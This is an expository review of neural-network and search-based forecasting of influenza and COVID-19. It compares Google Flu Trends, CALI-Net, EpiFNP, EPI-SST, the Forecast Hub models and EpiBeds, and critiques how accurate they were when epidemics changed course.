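Google had planned to update the model every year but kept the 2009 version because it performed well in the following seasons. Copeland and colleagues later calculated what other versions would have estimated at the peak of the 2012–13 season. Elastic Net is a form of regression that gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights of less useful queries towards zero.

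| Week beginning | CDC figure | Model in use | Same model, refitted to 2003–2012 | Elastic Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| 30 December | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| 6 January | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 January | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 January | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

Over these five weeks, refitting alone cuts the average error from 4.6 to 2.4 percentage points, and Elastic Net cuts it to 1.1. But Google's engineers tried these methods after they knew how the season had gone. The following season, Google used Elastic Net for its live estimates, along with a correction for news coverage. Lazer and colleagues found that these estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's.

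Lazer and colleagues improved the search-based estimate further by combining it with the CDC's latest figures, the time of year and the model's recent errors. For example, if the estimate for two weeks ago was 6% and the CDC now reports 4%, this week's estimate is probably too high as well. For 2011–13, the combination reduced the mean absolute error from 0.486 to 0.232. The CDC's data without searches had an error of 0.311, so the searches did add useful information. In 2013–14, the combination reduced the error from 0.211 to 0.085. With so few weeks, the national difference was not statistically significant, but the improvement across the ten regions was significant.

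This correction works because the errors lasted for months. No official figures are available to show the error in the first two weeks of a sudden change, such as the one in April 2009. *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn* (2014) goes further, proposing a model that reselects its queries and refits itself every week as new CDC data arrive. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

### Neural networks that use web searches

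Morris, Hayes and colleagues (2023) later used versions of both repairs in the neural networks they described in *Neural network models for influenza forecasting with associated uncertainty*. They gave the networks the CDC's past ILI rates as well as search data, and selected new queries for each test season. They started from 20,856 health-related queries and scored each one on its correlation with ILI over the previous five seasons and on how close its meaning was to influenza. A query about basketball would score poorly even if searches for it rose and fell with ILI.

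The best of Morris and colleagues' three networks, a recurrent network with gated units, takes in 56 days of ILI rates and search data. It forecasts both one day at a time, using each day's forecast as input for the next. Morris and colleagues count the horizon from the last official ILI rate, which they assume is two weeks old, while the search data run up to the present. A "14-day" forecast is therefore an estimate of the current rate, like those of Google Flu Trends, and only the 21-day and 28-day forecasts predict future rates.

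They tested the networks on the four flu seasons from 2015/16 to 2018/19. The recurrent network did better with search data than without, and at every horizon at least one network beat the persistence baseline. The team also compared its best network at each horizon with Dante, a leading statistical model. These are the mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over the four seasons:

| Days after the last official rate | Dante | Best network |
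|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 21 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The networks' average error was about 10% lower than Dante's, but they had no advantage at the longest horizon. The networks used two more weeks of search data, while Dante used ILI rates from 63 regions and states and was trained on seasons after the one it was forecasting. When Morris and colleagues removed the extra search data and trained the networks on later seasons too, the networks' advantage shrank to 5%.

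In that more even comparison, the networks did better than Dante in 2015/16, the season least like earlier ones, with a 28-day error of 0.47 against Dante's 0.54. Dante did better in 2018/19, the most typical season, with an error of 0.45 against the networks' 0.58. Morris and colleagues take this as a sign that search data are most useful in unusual seasons. Four seasons are little evidence for that, and 2015/16 was only slightly unusual. Its average correlation with earlier seasons was 0.74, compared with 0.81 for 2018/19.

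Morris and colleagues left out the 2019/20 and 2020/21 seasons, explaining that influenza had declined significantly and that the COVID-19 pandemic had made the CDC's ILI rates less reliable. These are good reasons not to use those seasons to measure how accurately the networks forecast influenza. But COVID-19 also causes fever and coughing, so people would have made many of the same searches without having the flu, and many changed their habits about seeing a doctor. Testing the networks on those seasons would have shown how they responded to such a change in their inputs.

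It is therefore unknown whether their forecasts would have been too high, as in 2013, or too low, as in 2009, and how much new data they would have needed to recover. It is also unclear whether their prediction intervals would have widened. The best network does not account for how far ahead it is forecasting, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that it may understate uncertainty at longer horizons even in ordinary seasons.

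The 2009 pandemic does not fill this gap, because it was part of the training data and the test periods ran only from about late October to June. Morris and colleagues mention early results from England in 2022/23, in which related models estimated ILI rates accurately during COVID-19 outbreaks. But those models estimated current rates rather than forecasting future ones, and the pandemic was already in its third year.

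## Neural influenza forecasts before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic

Morris and colleagues tested their networks only on seasons before the pandemic. Other teams have used the pandemic as a natural experiment, because the disruption had an external cause and began at a known time. In early 2020, COVID-19 patients were included in the counts that influenza models forecast. Influenza then almost disappeared, and it returned at irregular times when restrictions ended. *A hybrid STL–LightGBM framework with probabilistic forecasting for Influenza A incidence* describes this pattern in eight regions of the world.

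### COVID-19 patients in the influenza counts

The CDC's ILI rate is the percentage of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness. During the pandemic, COVID-19 patients counted as ILI, and changes in care-seeking could affect the total number of visits. If clinics see 1,000 patients a week and 50 have ILI, the rate is 5%. If the other 950 visits fall by half, the rate rises to 9.5% with no additional ILI cases. In the 2019–20 season, the US rate rose to a third peak in March 2020, at a time of year when it normally falls.

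*Steering a Historical Disease Forecasting Model Under a Pandemic* (Rodríguez, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2020) adapts an existing influenza network, EpiDeep, to the COVID-19 pandemic. The resulting model, CALI-Net, has two branches. The historical branch is EpiDeep, which forecasts the current season from its similarity to earlier ones. The new branch is a recurrent network that receives 15 COVID-related signals, including confirmed cases, hospital admissions, tests, digital thermometer readings and health-related tweets. Both branches feed into shared final layers, so the new branch can use patterns that EpiDeep found in 15 years of influenza data.

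The new branch had very little data of its own. The COVID-related signals began in January 2020, so by the end of February there were about eight weeks of them for each of 11 regions (ten groups of states and the country as a whole). To make up for this, the team trained the new branch partly to imitate EpiDeep. But EpiDeep was wrong about the pandemic weeks, so each training example has a weight Φ that determines how strongly the new branch should imitate it:

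```
Φ = 1 − (EpiDeep's squared error on this example) / (range of its squared errors)
```

Suppose EpiDeep's squared errors run from 0.1 to 4.1, a range of 4. Its best forecast then gets a weight Φ of 0.98, one with a squared error of 2 gets 0.5, and its worst gets roughly zero. The new branch copies EpiDeep where EpiDeep was right and learns from the actual outcomes elsewhere. Φ depends on EpiDeep's errors, so it can only be calculated for weeks whose outcome is known and can't identify the first week of a change. For the coming week, the network has to estimate from the COVID signals how far to depart from the historical pattern.

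The team tested forecasts one week ahead:

| Period in 2020 | ILI rate | Result for CALI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 9–11 | Unseasonal rise | Lower error than EpiDeep in all 11 regions |
| Weeks 12–15 | Decline | Lower error than EpiDeep in 6 of 11 regions |
| Weeks 9–15 | Both | Best or tied for best of all models in 5 of 11 regions |

The COVID signals helped during the rise. Over all seven weeks, however, Delta Density, a statistical model that uses only past ILI rates, was also the best in five regions, although it had missed the rise. Imitating EpiDeep improved most one-week-ahead forecasts but made the longer-range ones worse. The test was retrospective, because Rodríguez and colleagues collected the data in May 2020, after the weeks they forecast.

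### Point forecasts and uncertainty in 2019–20

CALI-Net needs signals about the new disease. EpiFNP, a network introduced in *When in Doubt* (Kamarthi, Kong and colleagues, 2021), uses only ILI rates and is designed to widen its prediction intervals when a season looks unfamiliar. It summarises the current season so far, and each past season, as a list of numbers. It then randomly links the current season to past ones, with a higher chance of a link when two seasons are more similar. The linked seasons inform the forecast and its spread. If the current season resembles no past season, there are few links, and this part of the model falls back on a broad default distribution.

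Kamarthi and colleagues report that EpiFNP's root mean square error (RMSE) for forecasts three weeks ahead in 2019–20 was 18% below that of the next best model, a recurrent neural process (RNP). They also report that EpiFNP's 95% intervals contained the whole third peak, and conclude that it was the only model to handle such unprecedented seasons reliably.

EpiFNP's intervals looked worse in a later test on the same season and at the same horizon. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EPI-SST*, compared it with their own model, which combines a transformer with a simple epidemic equation. For each coming week, the transformer adjusts a multiplier R, which acts as a reproduction number. R can at most roughly double or halve from one week to the next and must stay between 0.1 and 4. The model multiplies R by a weighted average of infections in the previous six weeks to get the new infections,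 from which it calculates the expected ILI rate. A separate part of the network sets the width of the forecast. During training, a penalty keeps that width close to a reference level, so that the network cannot offset a few large misses by making its forecasts very wide.

The test consisted of 33 weekly forecasts for the United States, from October 2019 to May 2020. Chen and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points and averaged the results:

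| Model | RMSE | CRPS | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPI-SST | 1.459 | 0.778 | 0.058 |
| EpiFNP | 1.452 | 0.884 | 0.254 |
| RNP | 2.008 | 1.208 | 0.134 |
| Deep state-space model | 2.818 | 1.786 | 0.245 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is closely related to the WIS and evaluates the whole forecast distribution. Calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual coverage for intervals from 1% to 99%. Lower values are better for both.

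EPI-SST, which combines the renewal equation with a transformer, gave no better point forecasts of the ILI rate than EpiFNP, a 2021 model. Its RMSE was 2.8% lower than EpiFNP's in the single training run that the paper presents first, but 0.5% higher over three runs. Its uncertainty estimates were much more accurate. Over the three runs, its CRPS was 12% lower than EpiFNP's, and its calibration error was 57% lower than that of the RNP, the best calibrated of the other models. The single run had shown larger reductions, of 17% and 79%.

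Calibration error can't be measured very precisely with only 33 forecasts. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of about 0.055 on 33 independent forecasts by chance. EPI-SST's 0.058 is therefore about as good as this test can show, and the 0.037 from the single run is probably luck. EpiFNP's 0.254 is too large to explain by chance. Its intervals were too narrow and contained, on average, about 25 percentage points fewer outcomes than they should have.

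That is hard to reconcile with Kamarthi and colleagues' account of the same season. A 95% interval can contain every outcome while narrower intervals contain too few, but the two papers' results for the RNP also differ. The RNP was the worst calibrated model three weeks ahead in Kamarthi and colleagues' six-season averages, with an error of 0.46, but the best of the older models in the later test. Chen and colleagues ran the released code of both models, so differences in training and settings are a likely cause. In each paper, the team's own model was the best calibrated.

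About 21 of the 33 weeks came before the unseasonal rise, so a good average score doesn't show that the intervals were reliable in March. Neither model had any information about COVID-19. Three weeks before the rise, they could at most have given it some probability.

None of these comparisons included a persistence baseline, a forecast that repeats the latest ILI rate, so it is unclear whether any of the networks did better than that in 2019–20. Rodríguez and colleagues use the term differently, for a model that predicts each week's average from past seasons.

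### Forecasts for Ontario after the pandemic

For the seasons after the pandemic, Din, Woldegerima and Wu (2026), in *Predicting influenza in the post-COVID era*, did include this baseline, and it had the lowest error of all. They forecast monthly laboratory-confirmed influenza cases in Ontario, Canada, one month ahead. The models received the cases and the average temperature in Toronto for the previous 12 months. The 143 months of data were divided as follows:

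| Period | Months | Use |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014–July 2017 | 43 | Training |
| August 2017–July 2020 | 36 | Choosing the settings |
| August 2020–July 2022 | 24 | Left out, almost no influenza |
| August 2022–November 2025 | 40 | Test |

The team compared an LSTM, a GRU and a transformer, each with a single main layer. The team trained all three for the same number of rounds with the same loss function, which gives extra weight to months with unusually high counts so that the networks learn the peaks.

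The four baselines were persistence, a seasonal baseline, SARIMAX and a random forest. The seasonal baseline repeats the count from the same month a year earlier. SARIMAX is a classical time-series model with a seasonal pattern and temperature as an additional input. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees. R² measures how much of the variation in cases a model explains. An R² of 0 means the model's forecasts are no better than forecasting the test-period average every month.

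| Model | Mean absolute error | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1,448 | 2,359 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 1,624 | 2,683 | 0.22 |
| SARIMAX | 1,716 | 2,703 | 0.21 |
| GRU | 1,663 | 2,822 | 0.13 |
| Seasonal baseline | 1,590 | 2,830 | 0.13 |
| Transformer | 2,164 | 2,941 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 1,757 | 2,974 | 0.04 |

The GRU, the best of the networks, had an RMSE 20% higher than persistence. The ranking of the models in the middle of the table is less certain because it depends on the inputs. Without temperature, the GRU had an RMSE of 2,744, lower than the random forest (2,797) and the classical time-series model (2,821) on the same data. Adding temperature improved the transformer, whose RMSE was 3,148 without it, but made the GRU slightly worse.

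Din and colleagues report that all three networks predicted the timing of the influenza season correctly but underestimated its peaks. Predicting the timing is a modest achievement for a model given the temperature and the last 12 months of cases, since influenza comes to Ontario every winter.

The paper graphs the missed peaks without giving their size, but a model's largest error must be at least its squared RMSE divided by its mean absolute error. The GRU's forecast was therefore off by about 4,800 cases or more in at least one month, and the LSTM's by about 5,000 or more. The monthly counts in the test period had a standard deviation of only about 3,000.

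Limits on the models' output partly explain why their forecasts were too low. Din and colleagues report that the seasons after the pandemic were larger than those in the training data. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot forecast more cases than the highest monthly count in that data. An LSTM or GRU with a linear output layer also has a maximum output. Persistence has no such limit because it repeats the latest count.

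But a persistence forecast repeats the previous month's count, so it predicts a peak one month late. If the monthly counts are 1,000, 6,000 and 2,000, it forecasts 1,000 for the peak month and 6,000 for the month after, which would give a hospital no warning. The networks forecast poorly, since their errors were even larger than persistence's, but persistence still isn't a useful planning tool.

### Covariate shift or concept shift

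Din and colleagues describe the change after the pandemic as a covariate shift, and the inputs did change. Each input window covers 12 consecutive calendar months, so every forecast for the first 12 test months, from August 2022 to July 2023, used at least one month from the period with almost no influenza. No training window resembled these. Later windows contained peaks higher than any in the training data.

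The relation between inputs and outcome probably also changed, which would be a concept shift. After two years with little influenza, fewer people had recent immunity, so the same number of cases in autumn could lead to a larger peak in winter. Din and colleagues write that the underlying epidemiological process has shifted, which fits "concept shift" better than the term in their title.

EMJ's *Climate Changes Alter Flu Patterns After Pandemic*, a news report about a study of southern China from 2011 to 2024, says that the relation between climate and influenza also changed after the pandemic. If the same happened in Ontario, the networks' temperature input would have become misleading. But southern China has a very different climate. The news report also claims that the change is permanent, which a few years of data can't show.

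A change in reporting may have contributed. The study counts laboratory-confirmed cases, which rise if laboratories test more people, and the models had no data on the number of tests. *A stacked ensemble model with NNLS-based weighting for influenza forecasting*, a study of Anhui Province in China, warns that pandemic restrictions may have affected how continuous and representative influenza surveillance was there.

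"Covariate shift" is therefore too narrow a description, although the published errors don't show how much each kind of change contributed. Breaking the errors down by month would help separate the causes. If errors were large mainly when the input window looked unlike the training data, the unfamiliar inputs would be the likely cause. Large errors after a familiar-looking window would suggest a change in testing or in the relation between the inputs and the forecast target.

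### Whether deep learning failed

Influenza's instability after the pandemic cannot fully explain the networks' errors, because persistence had an RMSE 16% to 21% lower than theirs under the same conditions. Din and colleagues argue that their results show this instability rather than a failure of deep learning, but these networks, trained in this way, did fail at the task.

The study is much weaker evidence about deep learning in general, because its networks had so little training data. Each example needs 12 months of history, so the 43 training months provided only 31 examples, with outcomes from three winters. An LSTM of this size has about 17,000 adjustable weights. Morris and colleagues used training data that began in 2004, and their networks beat persistence before the pandemic.

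The networks were also out of date because Din and colleagues did not retrain them during the test. A forecast for November 2025 came from a network trained on data up to July 2017. Persistence, in contrast, takes in each new count automatically. Other kinds of models have the same problem. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) applied a random forest trained before the pandemic to visits after it, and the errors became considerably larger for every shift except the night shift. The study recommends retraining as soon as there are enough new data. In Ontario, retraining every year would have shown how much of the networks' error came from their age. Another simple remedy would have been to forecast the change from the latest count instead of the count itself. A network that had learned nothing would then at least match persistence.

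It is also uncertain how much worse the networks became. Din and colleagues describe a "marked performance collapse", but they list errors only for the period after the pandemic. Their graphs show the LSTM and GRU following the peaks closely between 2017 and 2020. However, the team had chosen the networks' settings to minimise the error in those same years, which makes the fit look better than it would on new data. The paper also doesn't give the errors of persistence for those years, so readers cannot tell whether the networks were more accurate than persistence then.

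The test period is also short, with three complete winters and the start of a fourth. A single month could decide the ranking by RMSE, because one additional miss of about 9,800 cases would account for the GRU's entire excess in total squared error over persistence. The mean absolute error, which is less sensitive to single months, also favours persistence, by 13%, so the result probably doesn't depend on one peak alone.

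The paper's confidence intervals measure only how much the results vary when a model is retrained, so they do not capture this uncertainty. For persistence, which involves no training, the 95% interval for the RMSE runs from 2,359.18 to 2,359.18. The difference between the GRU and the LSTM is statistically significant (p < 0.0001) in the same limited sense. The GRU would very likely beat the LSTM again on these 40 months, but not necessarily in another winter.

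## COVID-19 forecasts during the Delta and Omicron waves

The Ontario study covered a single province and tested its models after the outcomes were known. The record of live COVID-19 forecasts, which teams submitted in advance, is much larger. Dozens of teams forecast every US state each week through the winter wave of 2020–21, the Delta wave of 2021 and the first weeks of Omicron that December. Forecasts of many kinds clearly failed when the epidemic changed direction. However, the record includes few pure neural networks, and the best-documented tests of learned models ended before Delta arrived.

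### The Forecast Hub

The CDC and the Reich Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst created the Forecast Hub. Each week, universities, companies, government agencies and a few individuals submitted forecasts in a standard format. For cases, a forecast consisted of seven quantiles for each place and horizon. For example, a 97.5% quantile of 1,000 means the team thinks there is a 97.5% chance of 1,000 cases or fewer. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile.

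The Hub's organisers combined the submissions into an ensemble by taking the median of all the models' values at each quantile. If five models had 97.5% quantiles of 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,500 and 9,000 cases, the ensemble's would be 1,100. The median protects the ensemble from a single absurd forecast, but the ensemble will also miss a surge that only one of the five models predicts.

The organisers asked for "unconditional" forecasts, with intervals that allow for every way conditions might change. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that, in practice, most models relied on particular assumptions about policy, behaviour and the virus. An interval that covers only the uncertainty under one set of assumptions is too narrow if those assumptions might not hold.

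### Case forecasts by epidemic phase

Lopez and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million of the Hub's case forecasts, which 24 teams made between late July 2020 and December 2021. Of these, 9.4 million were for counties and only 280,132 for states and territories, although Lopez and colleagues describe the whole set as state-level in their abstract.

To find out when the forecasts failed, they assigned each week in each state to one of four phases, based on estimates of the reproduction number:

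| Phase | Definition |
|---|---|
| Increasing | At least a 90% probability that the reproduction number is above 1 |
| Decreasing | At least a 90% probability that it is below 1 |
| Peak | Weeks between an increasing and a decreasing phase |
| Nadir | Weeks between a decreasing and an increasing phase |

A short dip between two increasing phases still counted as increasing. These definitions need data from later weeks, so forecasters could not have known the phase for certain at the time. The phase also describes the week being predicted, not the week when a team made the forecast, so a team may have made a four-week-ahead forecast for a week of growth during the nadir before it.

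After adjusting for horizon and the number of cases, Lopez and colleagues found that most models did worse when cases were increasing or decreasing than at peaks and low points. Teams generally forecast too few cases while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. They were most likely to forecast a clear increase for weeks that turned out to be the peak, because they projected continued growth just as it was ending.

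The persistence baseline still beat most teams in the increasing and decreasing phases, and Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider intervals.

The teams' intervals were much too narrow. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50%. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts had coverage below 50%. Forecasts were worse at four weeks than at one, with lower coverage and higher WIS. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level.

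The forecasts were worst during the Omicron wave. For the last set of ensemble forecasts the CDC published, in December 2021, reported case counts fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon, and the WIS was the highest of the whole period. The CDC then stopped publishing case forecasts.

Changes in reporting may explain part of the error. Lopez and colleagues repeated the analysis without weeks in which states had revised their counts, and again without weeks with outlying counts, and the results hardly changed. Excluding those weeks accounts for sudden corrections and backlogs, but it can't remove the effect of the gradual move to home tests.

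### The models that beat the baseline

Only seven of 22 models had a lower WIS than persistence at the state level, and 11 did at the national level. The abstract's statement that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline therefore doesn't match the paper's results.

Six models beat persistence at both levels. They were of very different kinds, as the descriptions by Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, show:

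| Model | Method |
|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Median of the submitted forecasts |
| LNQ-ens1 | Two models made of decision trees and one neural network |
| Microsoft-DeepSTIA | A deep network combined with SEIR equations |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | Epidemic equations fitted by regression |
| LANL-GrowthRate | A statistical model of the growth in infections |
| CU-select | SEIR equations for connected counties |

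Two of the six models combined a neural network with other components. CU-select was also one of the three models that assumed behaviour would change during the forecast period. The other two, both mechanistic, did not beat persistence at both levels, so this assumption did not ensure success.

LNQ-ens1 had the best scores. It was also the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic level, and its coverage was close to 95% in all four phases. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Relative WIS partly adjusts for the missing weeks, but coverage does not, so LNQ-ens1's coverage figures leave out the Delta and Omicron surges that the other teams' figures include.

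The team submitted the model's forecasts for about two-thirds of the 73 weeks, including nearly every week up to June 2021, so they must cover the large winter wave. This is the best evidence in the evaluation that a largely learned system can remain reliable while an epidemic is growing. How much the neural network contributed is unknown. The team weighted the three components by hand each week, based on how each had performed the week before, and the model's skill may have come from that judgement or from the decision trees.

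### Do the two evaluations disagree about ensembles?

Chharia and colleagues evaluated only the Hub's four-week-ahead case forecasts. They used a simpler measure, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the actual number of cases and averages the results. About two-thirds of the models did worse than the Hub's persistence baseline, and about one-third did worse than a straight line through recent data.

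The two studies agree on this point. Lopez and colleagues found that 15 of 22 models failed to beat a persistence forecast at the state level.

Lopez and colleagues found that ensemble forecasts outperformed other approaches. In Chharia and colleagues' results for the whole period, ensembles also did significantly better than every other type of model, but not significantly better than the two baselines. Their abstract seems to disagree with Lopez and colleagues because it states that no approach was superior, "including ensemble models".

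That last comparison had almost no chance of showing a statistically significant advantage for the ensembles. With ten ensembles and two baselines, for example, the study's rank test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if all ten ensembles beat both baselines.

The two studies also define "ensemble" differently. Lopez and colleagues focused mainly on the Hub's median ensemble, a single forecast. Chharia and colleagues averaged the errors of a whole category, which includes USC-SI_kJalpha, several teams' own combinations of models, and even the Hub's persistence baseline. This category could therefore have a poor average even if the Hub's median ensemble did well.

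The choice of measure also matters, because MAPE scores only the point forecast, while much of the Hub ensemble's advantage lay in its intervals, which reflect the disagreement among many models. MAPE also treats overestimates and underestimates differently. In the earlier growth example, a model forecast 207 cases and there were 655, an error of 68%. With those numbers reversed, the error would be 216%. An underestimate's error can never exceed 100%, so MAPE penalizes missed surges less than missed declines.

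Most of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from differing definitions of an ensemble, the use of point forecasts and an abstract that is more negative than its paper's results. The baseline explains little of it, since both studies used the Hub's persistence forecast, although MAPE doesn't account for that forecast's wide intervals. Geography probably explains little either, because the Hub ensemble's relative WIS was about the same for counties, states and the country.

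#### Whether errors grew over time

Chharia and colleagues also conclude that errors grew with each wave. Their figures support this for mechanistic models, which they call epidemiological, but not for machine learning:

| Period | Persistence | Epidemiological models | Machine-learning models | Models that beat both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2020 | 31% | 31% | 32% | 4 |
| September 2020–mid-February 2021 | 37% | 45% | 44% | 13 |
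| Mid-February–late July 2021 | 74% | 63% | 63% | 32 |
| Late July 2021–mid-January 2022 | 47% | 92% | 44% | 17 |

The text describes the two middle columns as averages for "successful" models, those that beat a baseline. That can't be right for the last period, when the epidemiological models' average error was almost twice that of either baseline. The columns more likely show averages for all models of each type.

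Persistence had its largest percentage error in the spring and early summer of 2021, when cases were so low that a small absolute error was a large percentage. Lopez and colleagues, however, found low WIS values for all models that June. Whether forecasts were getting worse therefore depends partly on the measure, but both studies found that many forecasts did badly in the last period, which combines Delta and the start of Omicron.

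In that period, the machine-learning models' average error was less than half that of the epidemiological models. This is weak evidence that learned models handled the new variants better, because only one machine-learning model beat both baselines and the difference between model types was not statistically significant in that wave. Chharia and colleagues also list only four models in the machine-learning category and describe just one of them, a recurrent network, as a neural network. They count Microsoft-DeepSTIA as an epidemiological model and LNQ-ens1 as an ensemble, so the category leaves out the two most successful entries with a neural component.

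Such a comparison can easily mislead. Another model, IQVIA_ACOE-STAN, which Chharia and colleagues describe as machine learning, had by far the lowest error over the whole timeline (5%), but it forecast only a short stretch in which cases never changed direction.

### DeepCOVID

The Georgia Tech group that developed CALI-Net also built DeepCOVID and submitted its forecasts to the Hub every week from April 2020. In DeepOutbreak's *COVID-19 SYMPTOM DATA CHALLENGE PHASE 2*, a white paper for a data competition, the group calls DeepCOVID the Hub's first purely data-driven deep-learning model. The network uses no epidemic equations, only past values of the series it forecasts and data on mobility, testing and other signals. To estimate uncertainty, the team trains it repeatedly on random resamples of the data.

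DeepCOVID forecast deaths and hospital admissions, not cases, so the evaluation by Lopez and colleagues does not include it. The DeepCOVID team reports that over three months of 2020, its live national death forecasts for one and two weeks ahead had a lower MAPE than the Hub ensemble's. Its live forecasts also succeeded in a period of change by predicting the height and timing of the second national peak in deaths three weeks in advance.

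The team then tested whether a daily survey of COVID-like symptoms would have improved the forecasts made between June and October 2020. The survey improved forecasts in 29 of 51 regions and revealed some changes of trend earlier. But for the country as a whole, it made performance 39% worse, and the network would have underestimated the peak that it had predicted correctly without the survey. Adding a signal of current conditions does not always improve forecasts, because the network also has to learn how the signal relates to deaths, and it had only a few months of data to learn from.

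The DeepCOVID group selected and reported these results itself, and they cover a single summer and early autumn. Cramer and colleagues found that the ensemble was more accurate than every contributing model over 79 weeks of death forecasts, up to October 2021. That finding is compatible with DeepCOVID's lead at short horizons in 2020, but the lead is unlikely to have lasted across all horizons and states.

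### Google's AI-augmented model

*A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* (Arık, Shor and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's hybrid model, which extends the SEIR equations with compartments for undocumented infections, hospital patients, intensive care and ventilators. Instead of fixed rates, the model uses learned functions called encoders, which calculate the rates from data such as mobility, weather, testing and school closures. If mobility rises, for example, the encoders can raise the contact rate, and the equations then determine how many more people fall ill.

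The team tested the model live in the United States and Japan for eight weeks, until 9 January 2021. It retrained the model every day and forecast the following 28 days. These are the average percentage errors for new deaths and new cases over the 28 days:

| | New deaths | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| United States, national total | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| US states, average | 24.2% | 37.8% |
| Japan, national total | 28.8% | 26.7% |

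The national errors for the US are lower partly because overestimates in some states cancel underestimates in others. Arık and colleagues also report an error of 1.4% for cumulative US deaths, but this is low partly because the total includes deaths from before the forecast. Suppose 250,000 people have already died and 50,000 more die in the next four weeks. A forecast of 40,000 new deaths is 20% too low, but the resulting cumulative total is only 3.3% too low.

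The model had a lower mean absolute error for cumulative deaths than 32 of 33 other models in the Hub, and the difference was statistically significant in 13 comparisons. For cases, its rank was lower and varied more, and no difference was significant. Arık and colleagues blame poor case data and the low weight they gave to case errors in training.

Arık and colleagues conclude that the model performs well even when people's behaviour changes considerably. The last test forecasts ran into February 2021, so the test period includes the turning point in January 2021, when, according to Lopez and colleagues, the Hub ensemble missed a large fall in cases. But the averages in the table do not separate the weeks around the turning point from the rest. Arık and colleagues also report that accuracy changed little in early January, when new variants began to emerge. Newly emerged variants cause few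 infections, so this is weak evidence of how the model would cope with a variant that becomes dominant.

The experiments in which the team removed parts of the model are more revealing. Replacing constant rates with rates learned from data improved the MAPE by 1.6% ± 2.9% for deaths and 2.2% ± 3.7% for cases, which could easily be chance. The learned rates are the part that should let the model respond to new conditions. Partial teacher forcing produced by far the largest gain, 34.9% ± 9.4% for deaths. This training technique mixes actual past values with the model's own predictions so that errors grow less from step to step.

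### Why death forecasts are an easier test

DeepCOVID and Google's model both did best on deaths, which lag behind cases. When transmission rises, the increase in cases gives models an early signal that deaths will rise too. Routine data contain no comparable early signal for forecasting cases. Lopez and colleagues note that most teams' death forecasts beat the baseline, unlike their case forecasts. Good death forecasts therefore don't show that a model can anticipate a change in transmission.

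What would really test a death model is a change in the number of deaths per case, a concept shift of the kind that Omicron brought for hospital admissions. Neither team's published test extends that far. (PandemicLLM, a later language model, was tested on later variants.)

### EpiBeds: a mechanistic model with the same problem

A poor forecast by a neural network during a surge is weak evidence against neural networks unless a mechanistic model did better under the same conditions. In England, a good mechanistic model failed during a surge. *EpiBeds* (Overton, Pellis and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which provided weekly forecasts of hospital demand to the National Health Service. It combines SEIR-type equations for infections with compartments for patients on wards and in intensive care. The transmission rate changes only on dates the team chose, most of them close to policy changes,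 and forecasts assume that the latest rate will continue.

The team evaluated two-week forecasts starting on the 1st and 15th of each month in 2020. The 90% intervals contained 77% of outcomes. Forecasts were accurate while transmission was stable, but the 1 December forecast missed the trend completely. England's second lockdown ended the next day, and the more contagious Alpha variant was already spreading.

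The team later estimated that the reproduction number was 0.80 at the start of the lockdown on 5 November, 1.15 from 18 November and 1.43 from 10 December, so transmission had begun to rise before the forecast. But the model assumes an average of about ten days from infection to hospital admission, so people infected on 18 November would typically have been admitted only around 28 November. The data used for the forecast therefore did not yet reflect the change, and correct equations could not make up for that.

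EpiBeds forecasts also became less accurate when the age mix of patients changed. In September and October, infections moved from younger to older people, who were less likely to go into intensive care and more likely to die. The model has no age groups, so its forecasts were too high for intensive-care beds and too low for deaths.

Overton and colleagues had an advantage that a purely data-driven network lacks. When a policy was about to change, they often submitted extra scenarios with different reproduction numbers. Hospitals could use these to see how a rise in transmission would affect demand for beds, even though the model could not predict the rise.

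### Neural networks compared with other models

The Hub's record is fairly good evidence that neural networks were not the only models to fail when the epidemic changed direction. Models with and without epidemic equations were overconfident in the same phases, and EpiBeds had the same weakness in another country and for another target. This suggests causes common to all the models, mainly inputs that do not yet reflect a change and prediction intervals that allow too little for one.

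It remains unclear whether neural networks did worse than mechanistic models during Delta and Omicron. Lopez and colleagues say they could not assess the effect of modelling approaches because teams described their methods only briefly and changed them over time. A team's data, manual adjustments and the weeks it skipped may have mattered as much as its type of model.

Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing models by type in *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*. They classified 36 county-level models as deep learning, compartmental, statistical, ensemble or baseline, and their data run to October 2022, well into the Omicron period. For compartmental and statistical models, they found significant differences in accuracy between some demographic groups and between urban and rural counties. But they measured how evenly errors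 were distributed, and an even distribution does not show that a model is accurate.

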